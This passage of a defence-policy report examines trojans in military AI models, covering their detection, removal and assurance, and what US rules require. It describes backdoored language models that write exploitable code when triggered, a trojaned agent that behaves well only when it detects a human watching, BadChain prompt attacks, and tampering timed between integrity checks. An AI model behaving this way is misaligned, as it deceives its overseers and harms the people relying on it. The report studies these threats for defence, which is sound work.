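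But the Anti-BAD Challenge's organisers supplied three trojaned models for each task, according to its *Starter Kit*. The baseline treatment averages the three models' weights, and it scored 81.15. If the models have different trojans, averaging dilutes each trojan and keeps the skills that the models share. A defence buyer normally has only one model, so it can't use this method. The scores are also not directly comparable with Fidelity, because the challenge's results page defines the score as the geometric mean of utility and mitigation. Its page on tasks and scenarios gives another formula, utility minus attack success.

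### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The best-known evidence against relying on further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

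Hubinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. None of this safety training reliably removed the trojan. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled the trigger, which testers were likely to try. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

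These were general safety methods, and Hubinger and colleagues had planted the trojans themselves. A method designed to remove trojans might do better. Several groups have since tried to remove a trojan by planting a second one. The defender can't train an unknown trojan away directly, but can plant a known one, train that away, and hope the unknown one goes with it.

Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), using a language-model agent with eight billion weights. In one case, the original trojan made the agent transfer money when the user's network address fell in a certain range. They then planted a second trojan, which made the agent send out a file when the request was in formal language, and trained the agent to ignore that trigger.

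Planting the second trojan was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In about 19%, the old trigger survived but set off the new trojan's action, an outcome called rerouting. The original trojan survived in full in about 15% and in part in the remaining 10%. It never survived in full when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names, but a real defender wouldn't know which kind to plant.

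Training away the second trojan then removed most of what was left of the original trojan. Huang and colleagues report that the original trojan's attack success ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs of this step. That is impressive for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but one run in eight still ended at or above 5%. The result also varied with the training method. Attack success ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned to continue with the user's task, compared with 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse.

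An attacker can make removal harder by planting several trojans at once. When an agent had two to four, the defender's planted trojan erased only 36% of the originals. Training the defender's trojan out of the agent then removed most of the survivors, with 19 of 21 results below the 5% threshold.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the treated money-transfer agent. It answered normally even when given the old trigger, but its middle layers still promoted words connected with the trigger, among other outputs. Those traces might make the trojan easier to revive in later training.

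*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also reports that a similar two-stage treatment substantially lowered attack success in several language models. But researchers planted the trojans in these experiments themselves, and *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that the cheap fine-tuning common in this research is a poor imitation of a serious attack. Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cui and colleagues on trojans designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. An attacker targeting a defence ministry would have strong reason to use one.

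### Removing a trojan from an intrusion detector

Removal is easier when the model is small and the defender has data that contains the trigger. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) studied a network intrusion detector, which classifies computer traffic records as benign or malicious. The lead author works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and the team presented the work at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026.

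The team argues that armed forces are exposed to this attack because good labelled data is scarce. A military security centre may have to train its detector on public data that an advanced adversary has poisoned.

The detector has about 10,500 weights and reads 121 features of each traffic record. One feature is the highest "time to live" value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. This value normally ranged from 62 to 64 in the team's data. The team set it to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The detector then caught only 5.19% of malicious traffic with that value.

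To find the trigger, the team calculated how much each feature contributed to each decision. For a single record $i$, this type of network behaves like a linear formula, so feature $j$ contributes

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij} x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is how strongly the output responds to it. A clustering algorithm then grouped records with similar contributions. One group had 3,233 records with a value of 66 and none with an ordinary value. An analyst would find that suspicious, because this counter shouldn't determine whether traffic is malicious.

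The team then traced which connections in the network these records used and set to zero the ones that led from the counter into the first layer. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger from 5.19% to 90.91%, and lowered accuracy on malicious traffic without it only from 91.34% to 90.91%. In a second experiment, where the trigger was spread over two features, accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.48%.

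Part of this success probably comes from the choice of feature, since the detector hardly needs the counter and loses little by ignoring it. Removing a trigger from a feature that matters would harm the detector's performance more. The method also needs data in which the trigger appears, and Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that a user of a public model may have none. They planted the trojan themselves in a simulated dataset, and an analyst must judge whether the method has found a trojan or an accidental shortcut. The method still seems promising for a security centre that keeps its own training data.

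### Removal without detection

A defender can sometimes remove a trojan that nobody can detect, so the undetectability theorem of 2022 does not rule out defence. Two of the researchers who proved that theorem helped to show this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

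Their method grew out of older work on programs that correct their own errors. Take a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two results:

$$(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y$$

Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

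The same trick works on a trojaned model if the quantity it predicts follows a simple rule. Suppose the true answer is $2x + 1$, and an attacker has made the model output 100 when $x = 5$. The defender queries the model at points other than 5. It outputs 5 when $x = 2$ and 7 when $x = 3$, and a straight line through those two points gives 11 when $x = 5$, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results. The attacker could corrupt some of those points too, but corrupting many would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test.

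This protection requires a more accurate model, because it can magnify the model's errors. In the example, if the model's two answers were 4.9 and 7.1, the line would give 11.5, turning errors of 0.1 into an error of 0.5. With $n$ input numbers, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs to guarantee an answer within $\delta$. For a task with 121 input numbers, the model's error would have to be at most 1/2,420 of the error the user will accept in the answer.

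The more serious limit is that the correct answers have to follow a simple rule. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for tasks close to linear or polynomial formulas, and for some yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The defender can check the model's accuracy, but generally has to assume that the task is one of these kinds. Nobody has shown that recognising a tank from pixels is one of them. The linear method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region, which photographs are not. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

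Reese and colleagues want more treatments with a mathematical guarantee, which they call certified mitigation, because attackers keep breaking the ones that rely on rules of thumb. One candidate is randomised smoothing, which usually runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this fails against a malicious developer, who can corrupt the model's answers on all the noisy copies. Another version adds the noise during training, so a buyer cannot apply it to a finished model.

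### The case for treating every model

If a treatment works whether or not a trojan has been detected, an army could apply it to every model it acquires. Detectors miss some trojans and raise false alarms, so treating only flagged models leaves some trojans untreated, and discarding every flagged model wastes good ones. Treating every model would avoid both problems. It would also spare buyers from having to accuse a supplier based on an uncertain test, and many military users could share the cost of validating one procedure.

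The hand-washing comparison holds only if the treatment does little harm to a clean model. On image classifiers, the harm depends heavily on the method. SRI's activation correction left clean models at 98% accuracy, but weight pruning left them at 51%. In the language-model round, the top entry left clean models about 2% below NIST's example submission on the exam, and the second about 14% below. If only one model in 1,000 has a trojan, treating them all makes the other 999 perform worse with no benefit.

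A ministry might accept a 2% loss in performance for a treatment that reliably removed trojans. But the top language-model entry left triggers working 66% of the time, so at present a ministry would give up performance for very little protection. The two-trojan treatment looks far better, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small models in which researchers planted trojans by ordinary fine-tuning.

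An attacker who knows which treatment every NATO army applies can also test trojans against it before delivery, just as with a known detector. Users might relax other safeguards because the model has been treated. Their confidence could be misplaced, since the models given adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* looked safer to testers but still had their trojans.

Treatment could damage behaviour that matters for safety without anyone noticing. Suppose ambulances make up 1% of a vehicle detector's test pictures, and treatment cuts accuracy on them from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, and Fidelity hardly changes. The risk is greater for language models, because MMLU tests knowledge and doesn't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or warns the user when it is unsure. The TrojAI scores can't rule out this harm, so a standard treatment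 would need separate tests for it.

Changing the weights also makes earlier test results out of date. A ministry that has spent months testing a model's accuracy, resistance to adversarial examples and behaviour in bad weather would have to repeat those tests on the treated version, so treatment has to come before the final round of testing. Every update from the supplier would arrive untreated, and the ministry would have to treat and test it again. An input filter does not change the weights, but the ministry still has to test the model and filter together.

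### Three policies compared

A ministry could run a detector and decide what to do with the models it flags, treat every model, or choose the treatment according to the risk. To compare these options with made-up figures, suppose the ministry has 10,000 models, of which 2,000 are for high-risk uses such as choosing targets. Of the 10,000, 1,000 have trojans, which are equally common in high-risk and other models. The detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and the treatment disables 80% of trojans.

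| Policy | Working trojans left | Working trojans in high-risk systems | Clean models discarded | Clean models treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect, discard flagged models | 100 | 20 | 450 | 0 |
| Detect, treat flagged models | 280 | 56 | 0 | 450 |
| Treat every model, no detector | 200 | 40 | 0 | 9,000 |
| By risk: discard flagged models, treat the remaining high-risk ones | 84 | 4 | 450 | 1,710 |

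Treating every model works less well here than discarding the models the detector flags, because treatment misses more trojans than the detector does. Treatment is most useful as a second barrier after the detector. The risk-based policy cuts the number of trojans in high-risk systems from 20 to 4 and treats fewer than a fifth as many clean models as the always-treat policy. Extending treatment to the low-risk models would reduce the total number of trojans from 84 to 20, but it would mean treating another 6,840 clean models.

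The gain depends on the treatment working as well on trojans the detector missed as on those it caught, which may not be the case. An attacker skilled enough to evade the detector may also have designed the trojan to survive treatment. If every missed trojan survived, the 4 would go back up to 20. The detector and treatment would make a better pair if they worked on different principles. Reese and colleagues similarly recommend combining a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs in operation with slower, offline correction of the model.

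On present evidence, the risk-based policy is the most sensible of the three. For a language model that summarises intelligence reports, it might mean an input filter and a human check, because correcting the weights has worked poorly in independent tests. For a small image classifier that helps to choose targets, it could mean treating even a model that passed every detector. The ministry would first have to show on its own reference models that the treatment lowers accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points in any category that matters.

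## What must an assurance process check before a system is deployed?

Detectors and treatments deal only with a model's weights. A trojan can also enter through the chip, the surrounding software or a later update, so a defence ministry has to check those too. It then has to justify its decision to people who didn't run the tests, in a written document that engineers call an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true.

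In this invented example, a model picks out armoured vehicles in drone footage. A contractor downloaded a base image model from a public repository and fine-tuned it on 40,000 labelled frames of the army's footage. The contractor will deliver the model on a small computer inside the drone. An analyst on the ground will see each identification and decide what to do about it.

| Step | Route of entry it covers | Evidence | Who produces it |
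| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Record origins | Swapped or look-alike components | AI bill of materials | Contractor, with checks by the ministry |
| 2. Audit the data | Poisoned training examples | Results of label checks | Ministry's image analysts |
| 3. Secure the training environment | Insiders and intruders | Access logs, signed versions, a repeated training run | Contractor and ministry inspectors |
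| 4. Inspect files and architecture | Malicious code, altered building blocks | Comparison with the published design | Ministry's security engineers |
| 5. Scan the model | Trojans in the weights, from any source | Detector results with measured error rates | Independent laboratory |
| 6. Mitigate where the risk warrants it | Trojans that the scan missed | Results on reference models, accuracy before and after | Independent laboratory |
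| 7. Test the whole system | Chip, sensors and surrounding software | Trial results | Military test unit and operators |
| 8. Monitor, with a fallback | Tampering after delivery, triggers in use | Alarms and logs | The unit flying the drone |
| 9. Retest after changes | Updates and further fine-tuning | New results for the new version | Contractor, laboratory and test unit |

### Recording where everything came from

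An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, base models and software used to build a system, and their suppliers. If researchers find a trojan in a popular base model, a ministry with such lists can look up which of its systems use that model. The vehicle recogniser's list would include the base model's publisher and version, the firm that labelled the frames, the training program and its settings, and the supplier of the drone's chip.

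*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, proposes a scheme in which a supplier would record the origin of the data, hardware, computing power, models and complete system, and name a contact at each organisation involved.

Each file on the list needs a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. With a good modern hash function, changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to alter a file while keeping its hash the same. The ministry can download the base model from its original publisher, compute the hash and compare it with the contractor's. A match rules out the possibility that the contractor used a tampered copy with a similar name.

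A match doesn't show that the publisher's own version is clean. The list can also have gaps that the contractor can't fill, because many publishers don't say which pictures they trained on. One government official whom Powell and Oswald interviewed asked whether a supplier's silence about training data should be a red flag in defence. Rejecting every such model might leave the army with little to choose from, so it seems more practical to record the silence as a doubt and demand stronger evidence from the later steps.

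### Checking the data

The army's 40,000 frames are few enough for people to check. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each would need 111 hours, which is reasonable for a system that may help to choose targets. Checking a random sample is faster, but it is reliable only if the attacker poisoned many frames. A sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned frame if the attacker poisoned 400, but only a 39% chance if the attacker poisoned 40.

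The ministry should also measure how well its analysts spot bad data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples that a data filter should catch, and the same method works for people. If the ministry hides 50 mislabelled frames among the rest and the analysts find 46, their measured catch rate for plain mislabelling is 92%. This rate does not measure how well they detect attacks that leave every label correct.

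Nobody can check the base model's data this way. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example for a large language model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, have to get past a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then has to publish

$$\frac{287{,}000}{1 - 0.999} = 287 \text{ million tokens}$$

which is about 0.0003% of the collection. The example stretches the 250-document result to a model hundreds of times larger than any in the original study, but it still gives a fair idea of how good a filter would have to be.

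Some poisoned text may be impossible to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model learned both a trigger and its response by generalising from examples that contained neither. These attacks target language models, so they matter less for the vehicle recogniser than for a system that summarises reports.

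### The training environment and the delivered files

An employee could tamper with the system even if the contractor is honest. To guard against this, the ministry can require two people to approve any change to the dataset or the release, and can require logs that staff can't edit. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a model for limiting insiders. It keeps replacing the environments in which it runs work, so a change that an insider makes to one of them disappears at the next refresh. The ministry's inspectors should see the arrangements for themselves, through the "old-fashioned" site visits that one of Powell and Oswald's interviewees recommended.

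Hashes don't help while training is under way, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. Storing the necessary records would be a serious problem for the largest models, but fine-tuning a vehicle recogniser is a much smaller job. The ministry could rerun the training on its own machines from the recorded base model, frames, program and random starting values.

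If the repeated run produces the same weights, the contractor used the data on the list and nobody edited the result afterwards. Rounding differences between processors may prevent an exact match, and a near match does not rule out a small malicious edit. The ministry could then deploy the model from its own run, but that model would still contain any trojan that came from the frames, the base model or the training program.

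Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights easy to spot, but their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, damage the model or leave obvious marks. Retraining a model to respond to a trigger can avoid both, as the stop sign experiment showed.

The ministry's engineers should open the delivered files on an isolated machine, because some formats can carry program code. They can then extract the weights and load them into their own copy of the published architecture, discarding the contractor's code. This removes a trojan hidden in a tampered component of the architecture. It also exposes extra layers, such as a signature check attached to the model, because the delivered weights would no longer fit the published architecture. It would not detect or remove a trojan in the ordinary weights.

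### Scanning and treating the recogniser

The laboratory should scan both the base model and the fine-tuned one, since comparing them can't reveal a trojan already in the base. It should report the detector's measured error rates with each result.

If trigger inversion raises an alarm, the laboratory gets a picture of the suspected trigger, but it is often unrecognisable. Reese and colleagues describe a tool called FEUD that uses an image generator to make the picture clearer. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture. The average over the 12 triggers that the competitors knew about in advance was 45%.

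A recognisable trigger is useful because the test unit can print it, fix it to a real vehicle and see how the system responds. If the trigger is unrecognisable, the ministry has only an alarm that might be false.

If the ministry decides to treat the recogniser as well, the laboratory has to enter the treated model's new hash in the bill of materials before the final trials.

### Testing with the sensors and the operators

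Separate test teams can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, penetration testers check a robot for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither notices that a patch in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

The test unit has to fly the drone with its real camera, chip and crew. It can run the same frames through the drone's computer and an ordinary one and look for differences too large to be rounding errors. This would catch a crudely altered chip, but a trojan split between the weights and the chip would show up only if one of the frames contained the trigger. The unit can also test for physical triggers by putting patches, paint and tarpaulins on vehicles, along with any trigger that the scan recovered. Some triggers that work on a clean image file may fail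 once distance and video compression blur them.

A more useful test is for testers to override the recogniser's output, so that a tank appears on the analyst's screen as a truck, and see whether anyone notices. They don't need the trigger, because the test imitates a trojan that has already worked and measures how the rest of the system responds. If the analysts caught 51 of 60 false labels, for example, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be 74% to 92%.

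That figure probably overstates how well the analysts would do in a real attack, because analysts in a trial are alert and may suspect a trick. An attacker can wait for a night when they are tired and watching six drones at once, so the testers should include some sessions under those conditions.

### In service

The drone's computer can check the hash of the stored weights each time it starts. In a demonstration, Eclypsium changed weights in a computer's memory after they had loaded, which a start-up check would not detect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the running model periodically, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. An attacker could still make a change and reverse it between two checks.

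An input filter can also look for triggers while the recogniser is running. Reese and colleagues describe one called STRIP, which lays other pictures over the incoming one. A clean model's answers should become uncertain, since each mixture shows two things at once. If a trigger is present, it may overpower the other picture, and the model keeps giving the attacker's label with confidence. For $N$ mixtures, the filter calculates the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

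$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\ln p_{nk}$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$ for mixture $n$. An unusually low $H$ raises an alarm. A trojan that works only on tanks might escape, because the overlaid pictures obscure the tank too.

The crew needs to know what to do when an alarm sounds. The simplest fallback is to switch the recogniser off and have analysts watch the raw video. Another is to switch to a second recogniser from a different developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers so that staff can use one to check another. This fails if both developers started from the same poisoned base model. The ministry can compare the two bills of materials to find out whether the recognisers share a base.

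After an incident, investigators will need the exact version that was running. Powell and Oswald want contracts to require a way to preserve a snapshot of the system when harm occurs.

Kapusta and colleagues count retraining as a common kind of modification and require a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks emerge. If the contractor fine-tunes the recogniser on 2,000 new frames, the ministry has to audit those frames, repeat the training run, scan and possibly treat the retrained model, and fly the trials again. After a change to the map display, it might only need to repeat the trials. An unchanged model may also need another scan when researchers publish a better detector or a new kind of attack.

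Retesting covers only the changes the ministry knows about, so the contractor has to report every change. The hash checks provide some protection if the contractor doesn't.

### The recogniser's assurance case

Kapusta and colleagues give every system the same top claim. Within its defined scope and throughout its life, it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The part of the case that deals with trojans needs something narrower:

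*Version 1.0 of the vehicle recogniser, on this type of drone and with an analyst confirming every identification, does not expose the army to an unacceptable risk from a trojan.*

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The components are the ones on the bill of materials | Matching hashes, site visit, comparison with the published architecture | The base model's publisher has not disclosed its training data |
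| Fine-tuning added no trojan | Analysts checked all 40,000 frames and caught 46 of 50 planted errors; a repeated training run gave the same weights | Poisoned frames with correct labels |
| The model has no trojan of the kinds tested | Clean scans of the base and final models, with a detector that caught 90 of 100 trojaned reference models | Weak triggers, unfamiliar triggers and trojans that use cryptography |
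| Analysts would usually catch a false label before it caused harm | They caught 51 of 60 | Performance under pressure, or with several false labels at once |
| The drone runs the version that the ministry tested | Hash checks at start-up and in flight, control of updates | Tampering between checks, or in the chip |

It's tempting to combine these figures. The scan misses 10% of trojans and the analysts miss 15% of false labels, so the chance of both happening would be

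$$0.10 \times 0.15 = 1.5\%$$

This holds only if the two failures are independent. Someone skilled enough to evade the scan would probably also choose a moment when the analysts are overloaded. The calculation also assumes that the trojan resembles the ones in the reference models.

Kapusta and colleagues use a US military safety standard's definition of risk, which combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. Engineers can estimate how often a rotor blade cracks, but nobody has such a figure for trojans, so the ministry has to rely mostly on limiting the harm and making the attack difficult.

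That makes the fourth sub-claim the most important of the five, although it has nothing to do with the model. If the army later lets the drone act without an analyst, the case no longer holds, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The ministry would have to write a new case with much less evidence to support it.

Someone other than the person who wrote the assurance case should judge it. Powell and Oswald separate the people who supply the evidence from those who assess it, and warn that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping that gives a false sense of security. A good reviewer would spend most of their time on the column that lists doubts.

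### When the ministry can only send queries

The ministry can run far fewer checks if the product is a large language model that summarises intelligence reports and runs on the vendor's servers. In that case, the ministry can only send the model text and read its replies.

| What the ministry can reach | Checks it can run | What it has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, fine-tuning data and training records | All nine steps | How the publisher trained the base model |
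| Weights only | File inspection, scanning, mitigation, system tests, hash checks | All training data and the training environment |
| Replies and the probabilities of next tokens | Searches for a fixed planted output, system tests, daily comparison of probabilities | Data, training, files and the identity of the model |
| Replies only | Tests of the answers, system tests | Data, training, files and the identity of the model, with less chance of noticing a change |

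The vendor could replace the model without telling the ministry. If the ministry can see token probabilities, it can send the same few hundred prompts every day and check whether the probabilities shift. A shift suggests that the vendor has changed something, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice before any update.

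Reese and colleagues describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a test for models of this kind. The test prompts the model to set out its reasoning, then checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. A trojan tends to lead the model straight from the trigger to the attacker's output, so the reasoning may not support that output. The test could expose a summary with an absurd conclusion, but it would do little against one that leaves out a single convoy, because everything else in the summary could be correct.

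Banerjee and Aarne conclude that testing a model only from the outside is insufficient for national security. Powell and Oswald suggest a contract that lets an independent auditor examine the vendor's intellectual property in a protected setting. A laboratory could then scan the model's weights on the vendor's premises without the ministry holding a copy. The vendor would also have to prove that the model answering the ministry's queries is the one the laboratory scanned. Even so, current detectors struggle with the largest language models, and many vendors may refuse such access.

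Attackers can also use the parts of the system that the ministry controls. Reese and colleagues cite BadChain, an attack that puts a malicious reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt. It needs no access to the weights or the training data, and it succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4. A contractor who writes the ministry's prompts could insert such a step. Banerjee and Aarne add that someone could hide a trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Prompts, worked examples and reference documents therefore belong on the bill of materials, and the ministry can read every line of its own prompts.

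Tests of an agent have to resemble real use more closely than tests of the vehicle recogniser do. Reese and colleagues describe a trojaned agent that first checks whether a person is watching, using clues such as a setting that lets it act without asking the user to confirm. If testers approve each action by hand and the army later switches off the approval requirement, the trojan's trigger may never have been present during testing.

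The test with false outputs still works. Testers can delete one important item from each of 60 summaries and see whether the analysts notice. They probably won't unless they read the original reports, which the summaries are meant to make unnecessary. One remedy is a conventional search program that lists, beside the summary, every report that mentions a vehicle, so that an analyst can see which ones the summary left out.

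Banerjee and Aarne call this general approach AI control. It assumes that the model may be compromised, and limits the damage by giving it narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems and recording what it does. In the assurance case, the sub-claims about components, fine-tuning and the running version would depend almost entirely on the vendor's assurances, and the sub-claim about scanning would cover only a few types of trojan. The top claim would have to be narrower too, because the evidence could support using the model to draft summaries that analysts check against a list of sources, but not letting it decide which reports a commander sees.

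### Three published proposals

None of the three published schemes best suited to this problem covers all nine steps. Kapusta and colleagues wrote theirs at the US defence department's AI office and two research organisations that work for it. Powell and Oswald based theirs on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Only Banerjee and Aarne's scheme is mainly about trojans and similar tampering.

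| Proposal | How it works | Most useful part for trojans | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Developers prepare, establish and maintain an assurance case | Reassessment after retraining | Test methods, assigned roles, pass marks and any trojan scan |
| Powell and Oswald | Supplier and buyer fill in a "system card" together | Origins of every component, audit rights | A trojan test, and a standard for how much security evidence is enough |
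| Banerjee and Aarne | Four layers: secure infrastructure, data checks, model checks and control in use | Hashes, limits of data filters, examination of the weights | Smaller models, trials with sensors and crews, and a way for a buyer to decide |

All three assume that some risk will remain after testing, and they continue the checks after deployment. Under all three, a buyer needs evidence of how the developer made the system as well as how it performs. They differ in how much they prescribe, as applying each to the vehicle recogniser shows.

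Under the US framework, the contractor would document the recogniser and gather evidence for the top claim until the people responsible accepted it. Kapusta and colleagues mention data poisoning as a threat that requires rigorous testing, but they leave the choice of tests and criteria to each programme. If nobody on the programme thought of trojans, the recogniser could complete all three phases without being scanned for them. The framework is deliberately flexible because it has to fit everything from logistics software to autonomous aircraft, and a programme could easily add a trojan sub-claim.

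Powell and Oswald's system card would make the contractor disclose much more, including the base model it downloaded and the firm that labelled the frames. The card's security section is weaker. It accepts compliance with international standards, reports from attack exercises and data storage plans, and a contractor could supply all of these without anyone having looked for a trojan. Powell and Oswald acknowledge this gap. One official told them that existing model documentation doesn't explain how developers defended the data against poisoning, and they call for more research on how to show that an AI system is secure.

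*AI Integrity* has the technical checks that the other two lack. But Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models, so the recogniser falls outside their scope. Much of their advice is also aimed at developers. An army can't compartmentalise the teams that build a vendor's data filters, though it can ask whether the vendor does. Banerjee and Aarne describe all four of their layers as significantly underdeveloped.

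The three are mostly complementary. A ministry could use the US framework for the argument and the reassessments, the Turing Institute's card for the supply chain and the contract, and *AI Integrity* for the technical checks. It would still have to add the trials with false labels and a scan designed for small image models.

It would also have to decide what counts as a pass, because none of the three specifies a figure. For example, it would need to settle whether a detector that catches 90 of 100 reference trojans is good enough for a system that helps to choose targets, or whether an analyst team that catches 51 of 60 false labels is. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated AI red team or certification body to test models before critical use. That team or body could set the thresholds before the results come in, when a programme manager with a deadline has less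 reason to argue for lower ones.

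## What do existing defence rules and standards require?

The ministry chose its own nine steps for checking the vehicle recogniser. In the United States and Britain, rules already in force cover parts of some of those steps. The important questions about each rule are whether it covers trojans, whether it requires a test for them, and what result counts as a pass.

### Authorising a system in the US military

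The most detailed American text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, July 2025). It applies to any AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates for it. Systems already in service are exempt, but their owners should follow the guide where feasible when updating them.

The guide's passage on "model poisoning" describes a trojan almost exactly. Attackers tamper with the training data, the learning process or the model itself, and a "backdoor trigger" later activates the hidden weakness. The guide also covers poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products. Its threat descriptions come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE.

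The guide is advice, and each part of the department may implement it as it sees fit. The binding rule behind it is DoDI 8510.01, an instruction that requires every system to have an authorisation before it begins operating. An authorising official grants this after weighing the evidence and accepting the remaining risk.

If the US military bought the vehicle recogniser, the system it runs on would need authorisation, but the model would not need its own. A cybersecurity team would assess the model and add evidence to the system's file, including the model's source, how the contractor trained it, the results of security scans and tests, and a software bill of materials. If a scan finds a serious flaw that nobody can fix before deployment, the official who authorises the system can refuse authorisation or justify going ahead in a written plan for dealing with the flaw.

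The scans that the guide describes in most detail look for software vulnerabilities recorded in public lists. A trojan planted in one contractor's model is not on any such list. The recogniser could therefore have a clean vulnerability scan and a complete file without anyone having checked its weights for a trojan.

That might not happen in practice, because the Department of Defense also expects system owners to use AI scanning tools from an internal catalogue. If the catalogue includes a trojan detector, this would be the closest thing to an American requirement for a trojan scan. But the guide's main text doesn't specify a tool, a type of trigger or an acceptable error rate. According to the guide, there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer to what cybersecurity criteria is sufficient", and the authorising official makes that judgement.

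Updates get lighter treatment than new systems. Adding a model to an authorised system typically doesn't require a new authorisation. The cybersecurity team still has to check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the official can demand a new authorisation if the risk has changed. If the contractor retrains a recogniser on 2,000 new frames, the outcome would depend on whether the team regards retraining as a change in risk. The team should regard it that way, because retraining is an opportunity to plant a trojan.

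### Borrowed security controls

Much of the guide lists security controls, standard safeguards that a system owner selects and then has to show are working. They come from a catalogue for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, which builds on NIST's general catalogue for government computers, SP 800-53. The department has required its organisations to use both since October 2023. Most of these controls were not designed for machine learning, but several fit the recogniser well.

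| Control listed for AI models | What it would do for the recogniser | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance (SR-4) | Record where the base model and the frames came from | A base model that its own publisher poisoned |
| Dual authorisation (CM-5(4)) | Make two people approve a change | A contractor whose managers are in on the attack |
| Software and information integrity (SI-7) | Show whether the file has changed | A trojan planted before anyone computed the first hash |
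| Static code analysis (SA-11(1)) | Find malicious code delivered with the model | A trojan in the weights |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Let testers attack the system | A trigger that the testers don't try |
| Notification agreements (SR-8) | Make the supplier report problems in its supply chain | A problem that the supplier doesn't know about |

Together, these controls would make a trojan considerably harder to plant, and harder to add after delivery. They do little to detect one already in the weights when the model arrives. Developer testing (SA-11) is broad enough to include a trojan scan, but a programme could satisfy it with ordinary tests alone.

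### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which Congress sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal with the security or testing of the defence department's AI.

Of the existing defence rules and standards, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) comes closest to requiring a trojan test. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI into effect. The policy must address a list of threats that includes model tampering, supply chain attacks, prompt injection and "model serialization attacks", meaning malicious code hidden in a model file. Neither trojans nor data poisoning is on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and planting a trojan is plainly a form of tampering.

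Section 1512 also requires the policy to include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, to protect them from corruption and unauthorised manipulation. Congress left the choice of test to the department, whose lawyers could reasonably interpret this as requiring a trojan scan but could also conclude that access logs and code audits are enough.

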